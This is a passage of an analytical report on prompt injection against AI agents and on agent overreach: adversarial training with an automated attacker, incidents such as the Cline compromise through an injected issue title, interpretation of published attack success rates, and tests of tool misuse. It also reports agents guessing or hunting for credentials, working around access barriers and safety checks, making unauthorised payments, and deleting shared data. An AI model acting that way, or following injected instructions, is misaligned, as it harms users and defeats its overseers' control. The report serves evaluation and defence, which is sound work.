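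### Training against an automated attacker

Nasr and colleagues attributed the poor results of training on attacks to developers' use of a fixed collection, which taught models to resist those attacks but not new ones. In image recognition, where researchers had worked on a similar problem for a decade, the training that helped searched for new attacks while the model was still learning.

OpenAI has tried this on a very large scale with GPT-Red, a language model it trained to attack other models, using roughly as much computing power as it uses for the later training stages of its main products. Wallace and colleagues describe a game between GPT-Red and a group of defending models. In each round, a defender works on an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code, and GPT-Red may alter one thing that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red tests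 drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, and an automated check rejects attacks that break the rules. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. Both learn from the result, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

The second half of the defender's reward matters because a model could otherwise resist every injection by refusing to read email, and nobody would want to use it. OpenAI tested for excessive refusal and found that the model's ordinary abilities had not suffered. The variety of defenders also mattered, because in early experiments with only one, GPT-Red tended to repeat one narrow type of attack.

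OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The comparison probably overstates GPT-Red's advantage somewhat, because GPT-5.1 joined the competition only for its second main wave and participants had less time to work on it. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

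OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. Attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, the type that Ye and colleagues studied, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. That test did not include the other safeguards that surround the model in a product.

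GPT-5.6 did less well on the hardest tests, which used attacks, datasets and one whole area of work, agentic coding, that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of the training. They chose the held-back attacks from the stronger half of GPT-Red's output. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. Because of grading errors, no model could have scored 100% on all of them, but those errors don't explain a shortfall this large. GPT-Red has also had less practice with images and with attacks that unfold over several exchanges, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it is weak at the latter. A model that learned from GPT-Red may well be weak in the same areas.

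### Whether anyone can solve it

In December 2025, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Seven months later, it reported a failure rate of one in 2,000 on direct injections, so it is fair to ask whether its earlier pessimism is out of date.

The disagreement is partly about what "solved" means. OpenAI was pessimistic because the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees hard to give, and a low failure rate is not a guarantee. Parameterised queries work even against SQL injections that nobody has thought of yet, whereas the figure for GPT-5.6 measures its performance against one attacker's output in one set of tests. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, also writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you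 'solve' and move on". Even the paper on GPT-Red calls robustness "far from solved".

There is also disagreement about what the training has taught. If Ye and colleagues are right that defences mostly memorise known attack patterns, each improvement will last only until someone finds a new one. The steep fall in successful imitation attacks doesn't settle this, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks of that type. The held-back tests are better evidence because they used unfamiliar attacks. A model that had only memorised known attacks should have done badly on them, but GPT-5.6 resisted more than half. The training therefore seems to generalise, but not nearly enough to rely on alone.

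Attackers will improve as well. OpenAI does not share GPT-Red, and outsiders lack the access OpenAI has to its own models' reasoning. But GPT-Red started out as GPT-5.5, and attackers can rent capable models too. Without special training, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human participants when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and it did considerably better when it could test drafts on the target.

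The gains of 2026 probably make casual attacks on the best models a waste of time, but they matter much less for an agent that can empty a bank account than for a product whose failure would be a nuisance. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences around the model and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some did well on existing benchmarks because they ignored text from outside, but did worse when the task required the agent to act on that text. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that agents also need limits outside the model, including designs that keep untrusted text from steering what the agent does.

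### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most published prompt injections are demonstrations by people who want the problem fixed. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which an emailed invitation could let an attacker locate someone, steal data and turn on a boiler. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that managed a real vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. These cases show that an attack can work on a real product, but nobody lost anything they hadn't agreed to risk.

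Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2–3 billion web pages a month, to find out what attackers are doing. According to an April 2026 post, its researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, had Google's Gemini model judge whether each was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Much of what they found was fairly harmless. Some site owners wanted visiting AI systems to change their tone as a joke, some wanted to keep them away, and others wanted them to recommend a business. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete the files on a user's computer. The malicious ones were crude, and the researchers thought the file-deleting type was unlikely to succeed.

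Malicious injections in Google's scan rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no total, so the increase could be dozens of pages or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media, private email and shared documents, and a search for known phrases will miss attacks with original wording. The scan is good evidence that people are experimenting with prompt injection, but it provides very little evidence about targeted attacks, because a competent attacker is unlikely to publish those on an open web page.

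By the summer, there were signs that people were trying to make money this way. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler found. In one, a website posing as software documentation told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other promoted a fake version of a cryptocurrency service. Zscaler tested its own agent on the first site with 26 models, and four made the payment. This shows that the attack could work, but not that it had succeeded against anyone outside the test.

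The clearest case of an attack reaching real users involves Cline, a coding agent. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen access token to publish an unauthorised version of its command-line program. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), this version was available for about eight hours and contained one change, which installed the agent OpenClaw on the user's computer. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

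The attacker got the token with the help of a prompt injection. Cline used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on its public project page. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an independent investigation, traced the break-in to a report with an injection in its title. The sorting agent had no credentials for publishing software, but Willison (2026) explains that its job shared a store of saved files with the nightly release job, which held those credentials. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could therefore tamper with files that the release job would load.

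Security researcher Adnan Khan had reported the weakness to Cline, received no answer and published the details on 9 February. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested it only on a copy of the project and that someone else carried out the attack. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline says the attacker delivered no malicious code. But thousands of downloads put an agent with wide access on people's computers without their consent, and the attacker could have used the same route to deliver something destructive.

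Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, said in November 2026 that thieves had used fake job interviews and one of its internal AI tools to steal a far larger sum, $6.3 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). The theft is poor evidence about prompt injection, because someone with an engineer's stolen credentials could misuse such a tool without injecting anything.

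## Reading published attack success rates

A developer that releases a new model usually publishes a system card, a long document describing the tests behind the release. Suppliers like to quote from these cards. Suppose the company that sells the furniture maker its assistant says that prompt injections succeed only 1% of the time against the underlying model, Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's September 2026 card for that model does include a 1.0% figure, along with all the others in this table.

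| Kind of work | Attacker | Tries per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tool use and computer use together | A fixed collection of attacks (the Gray Swan benchmark) | Up to 15 | 1.0% within 15 tries | – |
| Coding | Shade, an automated attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding | A stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
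| Computer use | Shade | 200 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Attacks developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%; 0 of 110 |

An honest salesperson could therefore say 0%, 1% or 57% about the same model.

### Attempts and scenarios

In the first coding test, fewer than one in ten attempts worked, but the attacker had 200 tries at each of the 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 31 of them. The success rate per attempt is the better guide to the furniture maker's risk from a stranger who sends one email, while the rate per scenario is better for judging the risk from someone who has singled out the firm and keeps writing.

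Counting successes by attempt or by scenario also changes how effective a safeguard looks. Against the stronger version of Shade, prompt injection probes cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but only reduced the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded from 38 to 36. The probes slowed the attacker and caused more failed attempts, which helps if somebody is watching for repeated failures. If nobody is, a patient attacker can still succeed in nearly as many scenarios.

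Neither count measures how much harm an attack did. Anthropic's staff checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. The Gray Swan benchmark consists of attempts to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing data, destroying it or making a payment the user didn't intend. A 1% success rate on that benchmark could therefore easily be worse than a 3% rate in the browser tests.

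### The kind of work

Testers use "surface" to mean the setting in which an agent works. The card covers four surfaces: coding, tool use, browser use and computer use. In computer use, the agent works through screenshots.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in computer use, where attacks succeeded within 15 tries 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The Shade attacker reversed the order of coding and computer use, succeeding in 9.26% of attempts in coding and 0.07% in computer use. The card therefore does not support a general claim that one surface is safer than another for this model. The ranking depends on the attacker, and the coding results also depend heavily on a second model that sometimes answers in place of Fable 5.1.

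A model's attack success rate can differ widely between surfaces, so a buyer who reads only one result may miss the risk on another. Citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

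The furniture maker's assistant reads mail, opens files and pays invoices through tool calls, so the most relevant result is the 0.0% for tool use. That is a good result, but it comes from the fixed collection of attacks. The card's tests with an automated attacker cover only coding and computer use, so the card has no result for this kind of product against an opponent who practised on the task.

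### Fixed attacks and attackers that learn

The benchmark is based on the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the participants' attacks and selected 1,804 that had worked well across several models. It runs these attacks against each new model in 37 scenarios. An attempt here means trying one of the ready-made attacks, so the attacker learns nothing from a failure.

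A fixed collection of attacks allows models to be compared under the same conditions. However, a model that resists familiar attacks may still fall to a new one, which Anthropic calls a common pitfall, citing Nasr and colleagues. The collection is also unfair to models targeted in the competition, because participants tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of its comparison.

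Shade, also from Gray Swan, is an automated attacker that combines a search for promising attacks, reinforcement learning (which trains a program by rewarding success), and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trains it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones.

This set-up favours the attacker in two ways. Gray Swan trained Shade on exactly the scenarios in the test, and Shade gets 200 tries at each. Real attackers seldom know their target's set-up so well, and repeated attempts raise their chance of being caught. Anthropic calls the arrangement deliberately permissive for these reasons. But the set-up also favours the model in one way, because Gray Swan did not train Shade on Fable 5.1 itself. An attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 might do better, and anyone can buy access to it.

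Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The table compares the two versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, against models that reason step by step before answering (which Anthropic calls thinking).

| Model | First Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
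| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The same Opus 5 model did much better than either Fable model against the first attacker and worse than both against the second. When Anthropic published the model's card on 24 July 2026, the company's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Less than six weeks later, Anthropic published the 90.93% rate. Cherny's remark was a fair reading of the tests available in July, but those tests used a weaker attacker. Anthropic now intends to use the stronger Shade as its main coding test, so future cards may contain rates that look alarming beside old ones even if the models have improved.

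The thinking setting also affects attack success rates, but not in a consistent direction. With thinking off, Sonnet 5 was about twice as vulnerable to the stronger Shade (40.30%), while Opus 5 was slightly less vulnerable (84.94%). Gray Swan also found that it had mislabelled some results in earlier cards. Runs marked "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had let the model think because the software's default had changed. The September card uses corrected settings, so a difference between it and an older card may come from the mislabelling.

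### Safeguards on or off

Some published rates describe configurations that customers cannot buy. Anthropic ran its browser test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, with the probes switched off to test the model alone, but the version sold to customers always runs those probes. With auto mode, which adds a check on outgoing tool calls, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios.

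For a Cowork customer, the relevant result is the one measured with the safeguards that customer will have on. Anthropic's probes and auto mode belong to Anthropic's products. If the furniture maker's supplier has built its own assistant around the model, that assistant may have equivalent safeguards, weaker ones or none. Until the supplier shows which, it is safer for the furniture maker to assume the rate measured without safeguards.

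The effect of probes varies too much across models and tests for a discount worked out from one test to be applied elsewhere. Against the stronger Shade, probes cut the attack success rate by four fifths for Opus 5 but by less than a fifth for Sonnet 5 with thinking. In computer use, they made no difference to Fable 5.1, which had only two failures without them. In one set of runs with the first Shade, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded slightly more often with probes (0.20% of attempts) than without (0.15%). Out of 8,000 attempts, that is about 16 successes against 12, a difference that chance could easily produce.

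Comparisons between developers have a similar problem. The Claude models in the Gray Swan benchmark ran without protection aimed at prompt injection, though their filters for dangerous subjects were on. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tests other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra protection. If those services do, the benchmark understates the Claude models' lead.

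### Which model answered

Anthropic calls it a fallback when one of Fable 5.1's safety filters passes a request to an older model. Requests about hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8, and those about dangerous biology go to Opus 5. Fallbacks are meant to keep people from misusing the newest model's abilities and have little to do with prompt injection. But the older model then has to handle any malicious text in the inbox or project folder.

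The September card was the first to include fallbacks in Anthropic's injection results, and it breaks down the successful attacks by the model that answered.

| Test of Fable 5.1, without probes | Share answered by an older model | Successes against the older model | Successes against Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 23% | 1 | 4 |
| Coding, first Shade | 95% | All | 0 of 369 requests |
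| Coding, stronger Shade | About 64% | All | 0 of 2,826 requests |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Browser | 16% | 21 | 8 |

In the test with the 56.87% attack success rate, every successful attack was on Opus 4.8. That model answered about 64% of the requests, so attacks on it must have succeeded nearly 90% of the time. The same calculation for the first Shade test gives a little under 10%, which agrees with the 9.77% that Anthropic reports.

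Fable 5.1 is probably more resistant than the older models, since Fable 5 and Opus 5 both failed under the same stronger attacker when they answered for themselves, and Fable 5.1 did not. But the 2,826 requests it answered were not a random selection. They were the ones that the filters let through, and they may have contained attacks of a different and easier type than those that triggered a fallback. These figures therefore don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the requests that went to the fallback model. Nor is Fable 5.1 immune, because the other rows contain 13 successes against the model itself.

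The distinction matters less to a customer than to a researcher, because the customer's files are gone whichever model sent them. The customer needs to know how often sessions will fall back to the older model. When Anthropic introduced this arrangement for the previous Fable model in June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put fallbacks at less than 5% of sessions on average. In the coding tests of Fable 5.1, they were the majority. An office assistant's rate is likely to be nearer the first figure than a coding agent's is, but the average for ordinary sessions is a poor guide to the rate during an attack.

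On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded in 0.06% of runs when the older fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered and in 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. Opus 4.8 was about as safe as Fable 5.1 against this fixed set of attacks, but far less safe against an attacker trained on the task. A reviewer who saw only the benchmark results would have missed that the fallback was the weakest part of the product.

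Anthropic is working on how its filters interact. In the meantime, the furniture maker can ask its supplier whether any other model ever answers requests, and whether the quoted attack success rate covers that model. The same questions apply to products that save money by sending simple requests to a cheaper model.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

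1 − (1 − p)^k

A success rate of 1% per attempt becomes 14% over 15 attempts, 63% over 100 and 87% over 200, so a rate means little without the number of attempts. The supplier's 1% would be a much worse result if it were the rate for a single attempt.

Real attempts are not independent, though, and the formula usually overestimates the success rate. The next table compares its estimates, calculated from the single-attempt rates in the Gray Swan benchmark, with the rates Anthropic reports.

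| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

(Anthropic rounds the first entry to 0.1%. The more exact figure comes from its count of five successes in 7,124 runs.)

The formula works for Fable 5.1, which had too few failures for much clustering. For the other two models, it overestimates the success rate by more than rounding can explain. It fails completely with more attempts and a weaker model. At 17.8% per attempt, it predicts that an attacker targeting Opus 4.6 would have a more than 78% chance of success by the eighth try and near certainty long before the 200th. VentureBeat reports an actual figure of 78.6% after 200 tries.

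The 78.6% figure equals 11 out of 14, and the figure with safeguards, 57.1%, equals 8 out of 14. Anthropic's later computer-use tests also have 14 scenarios, so the attacker most likely broke 11 scenarios, many of them quickly, and then spent the rest of its 200 tries failing on the remaining three.

In a made-up set of ten scenarios, an attack works half the time in one and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 5% per attempt, so the formula predicts a 54% chance of success within 15 attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly break the one weak scenario and never break the others, so the actual success rate is 10%. When scenarios differ in this way, applying the formula to their average success rate overstates how many the attacker will eventually break.

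The coding results for Sonnet 5 have the same pattern. With thinking on, the first Shade succeeded in 0.3% of 8,000 attempts, or about 24 times. Those successes came from only seven of the 40 scenarios, whereas roughly 18 scenarios would have had at least one if the successes had fallen at random.

An average rate across 40 scenarios can be far too low for a particular firm, because the firm uses an assistant for only three or four tasks and one of them may be the weak one. In the made-up case, a firm with the weak task faces a 50% chance of a successful attack from the first email, while the other nine firms face none. A list of results by scenario is therefore much more useful than an average, provided the reviewer can find a scenario that resembles the firm's own work.

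Dependence between attempts can also make the formula's result too low. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the tenth try than on the first. A fixed collection of attacks doesn't include this learning, which is another reason not to use a benchmark's single-attempt rate to forecast how often a determined person would succeed over many attempts.

### What zero failures can prove

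No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in the 110 browser scenarios with auto mode on. The true success rate could still be above zero, because the tests may have missed a rare failure.

If a test of n independent trials produces no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n for the true failure rate, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that would still produce no failures one time in 20. For small p, the answer is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

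For 110 scenarios, the limit is 3/110, or about 2.7%. The test is therefore consistent with a product that never fails on such scenarios or one that fails on one in 40. Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%.

Counting scenarios gives a limit of 2.7%, which is more cautious than the 0.27% obtained by dividing by all 1,100 attempts, ten per scenario. Attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, as the earlier results showed, so ten of them contain much less information than ten separate scenarios would. The 2.7% refers to the share of scenarios that an attacker could break in ten tries. The chance that any given web page will hijack the agent is presumably far lower, because most pages contain no attack.

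For the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the coding test, the rule gives a limit of about 0.1%. The same caution applies here, because the requests came from at most 40 scenarios and the filters had sorted them first.

Small differences near zero deserve the same suspicion. With auto mode on, Fable 5, the previous model, failed in one browser scenario out of 110, and Fable 5.1 failed in none. The one successful attack went through a fallback to Opus 4.8 and is too little evidence for choosing between the two models. Anthropic likewise treats the gap between two successful attacks on Fable 5.1 and five on Opus 5 in its computer-use results as noise.

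The rule of three also accounts only for sampling error, and it assumes that the test scenarios are a fair sample of those the product will meet. The browser scenario testers developed their attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. The attacks were good, since 29 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the safeguards off. But nobody in this test adjusted an attack to get past auto mode, so the result can't put an upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who does.

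In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gave much weight to a similar result, in which no attack on that model succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, a true success rate of up to 2.3% is consistent with that result. In September's browser test, Opus 5 again had no failures with auto mode on, but it failed in 7 of 110 scenarios with the safeguards off. "May have solved" was too strong even for the product, and the model on its own had certainly not solved browser prompt injection.

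### When the benchmark changes

Opus 5 appears to have become more vulnerable over the summer. According to The Decoder, its attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark in July was 2.0% within 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model on a benchmark with the same name.

At least two things had changed. Anthropic dropped some older models that had been targets in recent competitions, which allowed it to report on nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. It also included fallbacks in the results for the first time, so an older model now answered some of the requests.

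The new scenarios and attacks are a more likely explanation than fallbacks for the rise in Fable 5's attack success rate from 2.8% to 6.5%. If fallbacks had caused the rise, attacks should have succeeded more often on the 60% of requests that an older model answered in the September test. They succeeded slightly less often on those requests (1.13%) than on the others (1.43%). Anthropic does not give the same breakdown for Opus 5.

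The overall rate for Fable 5 on a single attempt is 0.6%, which is lower than either of the two rates that should average to it. The two sets of figures must weight the attempts differently, and the card does not explain how. The discrepancy makes little difference to the argument, but a reviewer should ask about it before relying on the second decimal place.

Models should be compared only within one table. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is clearly better than the 4.8% for Opus 5 in the same table. Comparing it with July's 2.0% would make the progress look about half as large. A supplier could mislead buyers by quoting the July figure for its own product and the September figure for a competitor's, even though both figures come from genuine sources.

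### Comparing developers

Honestly reported attack success rates for the same model can differ widely, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show. In the company's internal tests, Astra had a defence rate of 99.79%, meaning 0.21% of attacks succeeded. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate was 8.5% within 15 attempts.

Part of the gap comes from how attempts are counted. If the internal figure is a rate for single attempts, the formula turns 0.21% into about 3.1% over 15 independent attempts. The remaining difference is still large, and probably larger than this calculation suggests, because the formula tends to overestimate the success rate over repeated attempts. The rest presumably comes from differences in the attacks and tasks. OpenAI designed its own test, while Gray Swan's attacks came from the public competition.

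Presenting a result as a defence rate also makes it look better. A rise from 99.5% to 99.79% would mean that more than half of the successful attacks had stopped working, though the change looks trivial. Reviewers are better off converting every defence rate into a failure rate before comparing results.

Astra's 8.5% and Fable 5.1's 1.0% both measure how often attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, and the attacks came from the same firm, so the two figures are more comparable than most pairs from rival developers. Fable 5.1 probably resists these attacks better, but the exact ratio is doubtful because the figures may come from different versions of the benchmark. In Anthropic's September comparison, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate of any other developer's model, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Astra's 8.5% is lower than Gemini's rate, so it must come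 from another round of testing. Astra and Fable 5.1 may also have been tested with different safeguards.

Other testers, unlike developers, have an interest in high rates. The security company PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and publishes its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*. The benchmark adapts real-world attack chains to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and uses a program to check whether the attacker has reached the goal. *FrontierBreach* claims higher success rates against leading models than other benchmarks achieve, and claims to be the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, earlier tests found no successful attacks on that model because the tests were limited. But PromptArmor set out to find attacks that work, so its rates are a poor estimate of how often attacks will succeed in an ordinary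 office.

### Scores for the version in use

Developers now replace their models so quickly that a score is often out of date by the time a buyer reads it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Fable 5.1, and summarised its injection results as similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every test. That comparison is reassuring only if the buyer knows Opus 5's own results. In the September card, Opus 5's rates ran from zero in the browser with auto mode to 90.93% in coding against the stronger Shade, and a model could match that higher rate and still be easy to attack.

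The summary also shows how two kinds of score can be confused. Of the models in Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Those tests measure what a model does when its own user asks for something harmful, such as help with an attack on someone else. A model that refuses most of these requests can still follow malicious instructions in a stranger's email, and one that refuses few can resist them. A supplier's refusal rate therefore doesn't answer a question about prompt injection.

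Fable 5.1 also has a successor, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November, again as a single model with two sets of safeguards. A change to the model, the filters that trigger a fallback, or the older model used as the fallback could raise or lower the injection rates. If the furniture maker's supplier has switched to Fable 5.2 and still quotes the 1%, that figure is for a model its customers no longer use.

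## Tool misuse: agents that overstep and tools that cannot be trusted

Attack success rates measure how well a product resists hostile text, but an agent product can also cause a loss when nothing it reads is hostile. Suppose the furniture maker's office manager asks the assistant why a delivery of oak is late. The supplier truthfully replies that it is holding the order until the firm pays an overdue invoice, and the assistant pays it, although the manager only asked for an explanation.

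On another day, the office manager asks the assistant to email a quotation to a customer. The model handles the request correctly, but the connector that sends the mail also copies every message to a stranger.

The payment is an example of overreach, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to finish the user's task. A reviewer needs to distinguish overreach from a bad tool because they need different fixes. Clearer instructions might have prevented the payment, but no instruction to the model will stop a connector from copying mail.

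### Why agents overreach

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* separates overeager behaviour from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using a password it came across. An agent making an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, for example because it mistakes a shared database for a test copy. Anthropic also considers models that pursue their own goals, but says it does not currently see this in practice.

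OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly attributes most of the misaligned behaviour of coding agents to eagerness to finish the task, combined with an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

Training can accidentally teach agents to overstep. While training the model behind Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use exercises began at a login screen without supplying a password. The model could finish the exercise by guessing a common one, so training rewarded guessing. Anthropic then tested its models on other tasks with a login screen and no password, and every production Claude model tried to obtain credentials every time. An audit found that about half of the computer-use exercises either rewarded cheating or made it possible. Anthropic has temporarily removed them from future training, which may help later models but does not change models already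 on sale.

### OpenAI's workplace tests

OpenAI placed its models in realistic versions of office software for email, messaging, project management and sales. Each task could be completed safely, but ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions made it easy for an agent to send the wrong document or buy something nobody had approved.

The models ran with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on which actions need the user's approval first. The table shows the percentage of runs with a misaligned outcome for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

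| Harm | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| Sending data where it should not go | 4.3% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| Destructive actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Disrupting a service | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Weakening security | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
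| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 1.7% | 1.4% | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| Getting round restrictions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Some rates for individual harms are higher than the overall rate, so OpenAI must have calculated them over different sets of tasks, and they cannot be added together.

The policy is on by default, so the relevant comparison for customers is 3.0% with 8.0%. Astra is still clearly better, but its lead is about half as large as it is without the policy. The largest reduction was in Sol's unauthorised transactions, which fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The policy made no real difference to how often Astra disclosed data. A likely reason is that an agent asks for approval only when it recognises that an action needs it, and a payment is easier to recognise than a wrong attachment.

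These figures are not production rates, because OpenAI built the tests to be hard. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 runs, or 0.063%, for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The workplace rate of 3.0% is almost 50 times higher. The two tests cover different work and count different things, so the true rate for an office assistant could be close to either or somewhere in between. The table is more useful for showing the furniture maker which actions to check, since Astra is weakest on payments and disclosures and the assistant can make both.

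### Limits that nobody spelled out

Another OpenAI test examined how agents respond to barriers, such as a message denying access. The agent should respect the barrier, even if the task remains unfinished. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off other safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. This test was also designed to elicit failures, so the 19% figure doesn't measure how often Astra ignores barriers in ordinary use.

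Astra did better when the refusal came with an explicit instruction. Codex has an automatic reviewer, a second model that can block risky commands and send the agent an instruction not to try anything similar. After such a refusal, Sol tried again or looked for a way around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. The two tests used different tasks, so the wording of the refusal may not explain the whole difference in Astra's results.

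The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a more direct comparison, which OpenAI includes in the card. The institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside parties in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that they might be, so it might behave differently on a real network. Even so, stating the limits more clearly, which takes little effort, cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%.

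Limits are harder to state for an agent that works continuously. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published tests of dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle recurring work through email, Slack and other services. In one test, a dot received an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final task, all in the same environment. What it was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so, so the dot had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense.

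OpenAI found scope violations in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and in 19.7% with ten. The violations were of moderate severity, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document. None caused a severe breach. The test was deliberately difficult, so it doesn't measure how often dots exceed their scope in customer use.

A longer run of tasks gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, which explains much of the increase. If each task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would rise to about 14% over twelve. The observed rate was higher, so the agent may also lose track of which permission belonged to which task, though chance could explain some of the gap. Giving the dots an explicit reasoning budget improved the results in the longer version.

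Dots did better when someone explicitly changed a permission during a task. They responded correctly in all 17 such cases, although with so few cases the true failure rate could be as high as 16%. The furniture maker's assistant might handle a whole day's enquiries, quotations and invoices in one session. If the office manager lets it look up a customer's home address for a delivery, the manager may need to tell it that the permission covers only that delivery.

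### Overreach in real work

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. In one, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent also deleted copies on the shared server, which the user may not have intended. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to cancel the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Other agents searched for spare credentials after a login failed, or tried to skip a safety check that was blocking a release.

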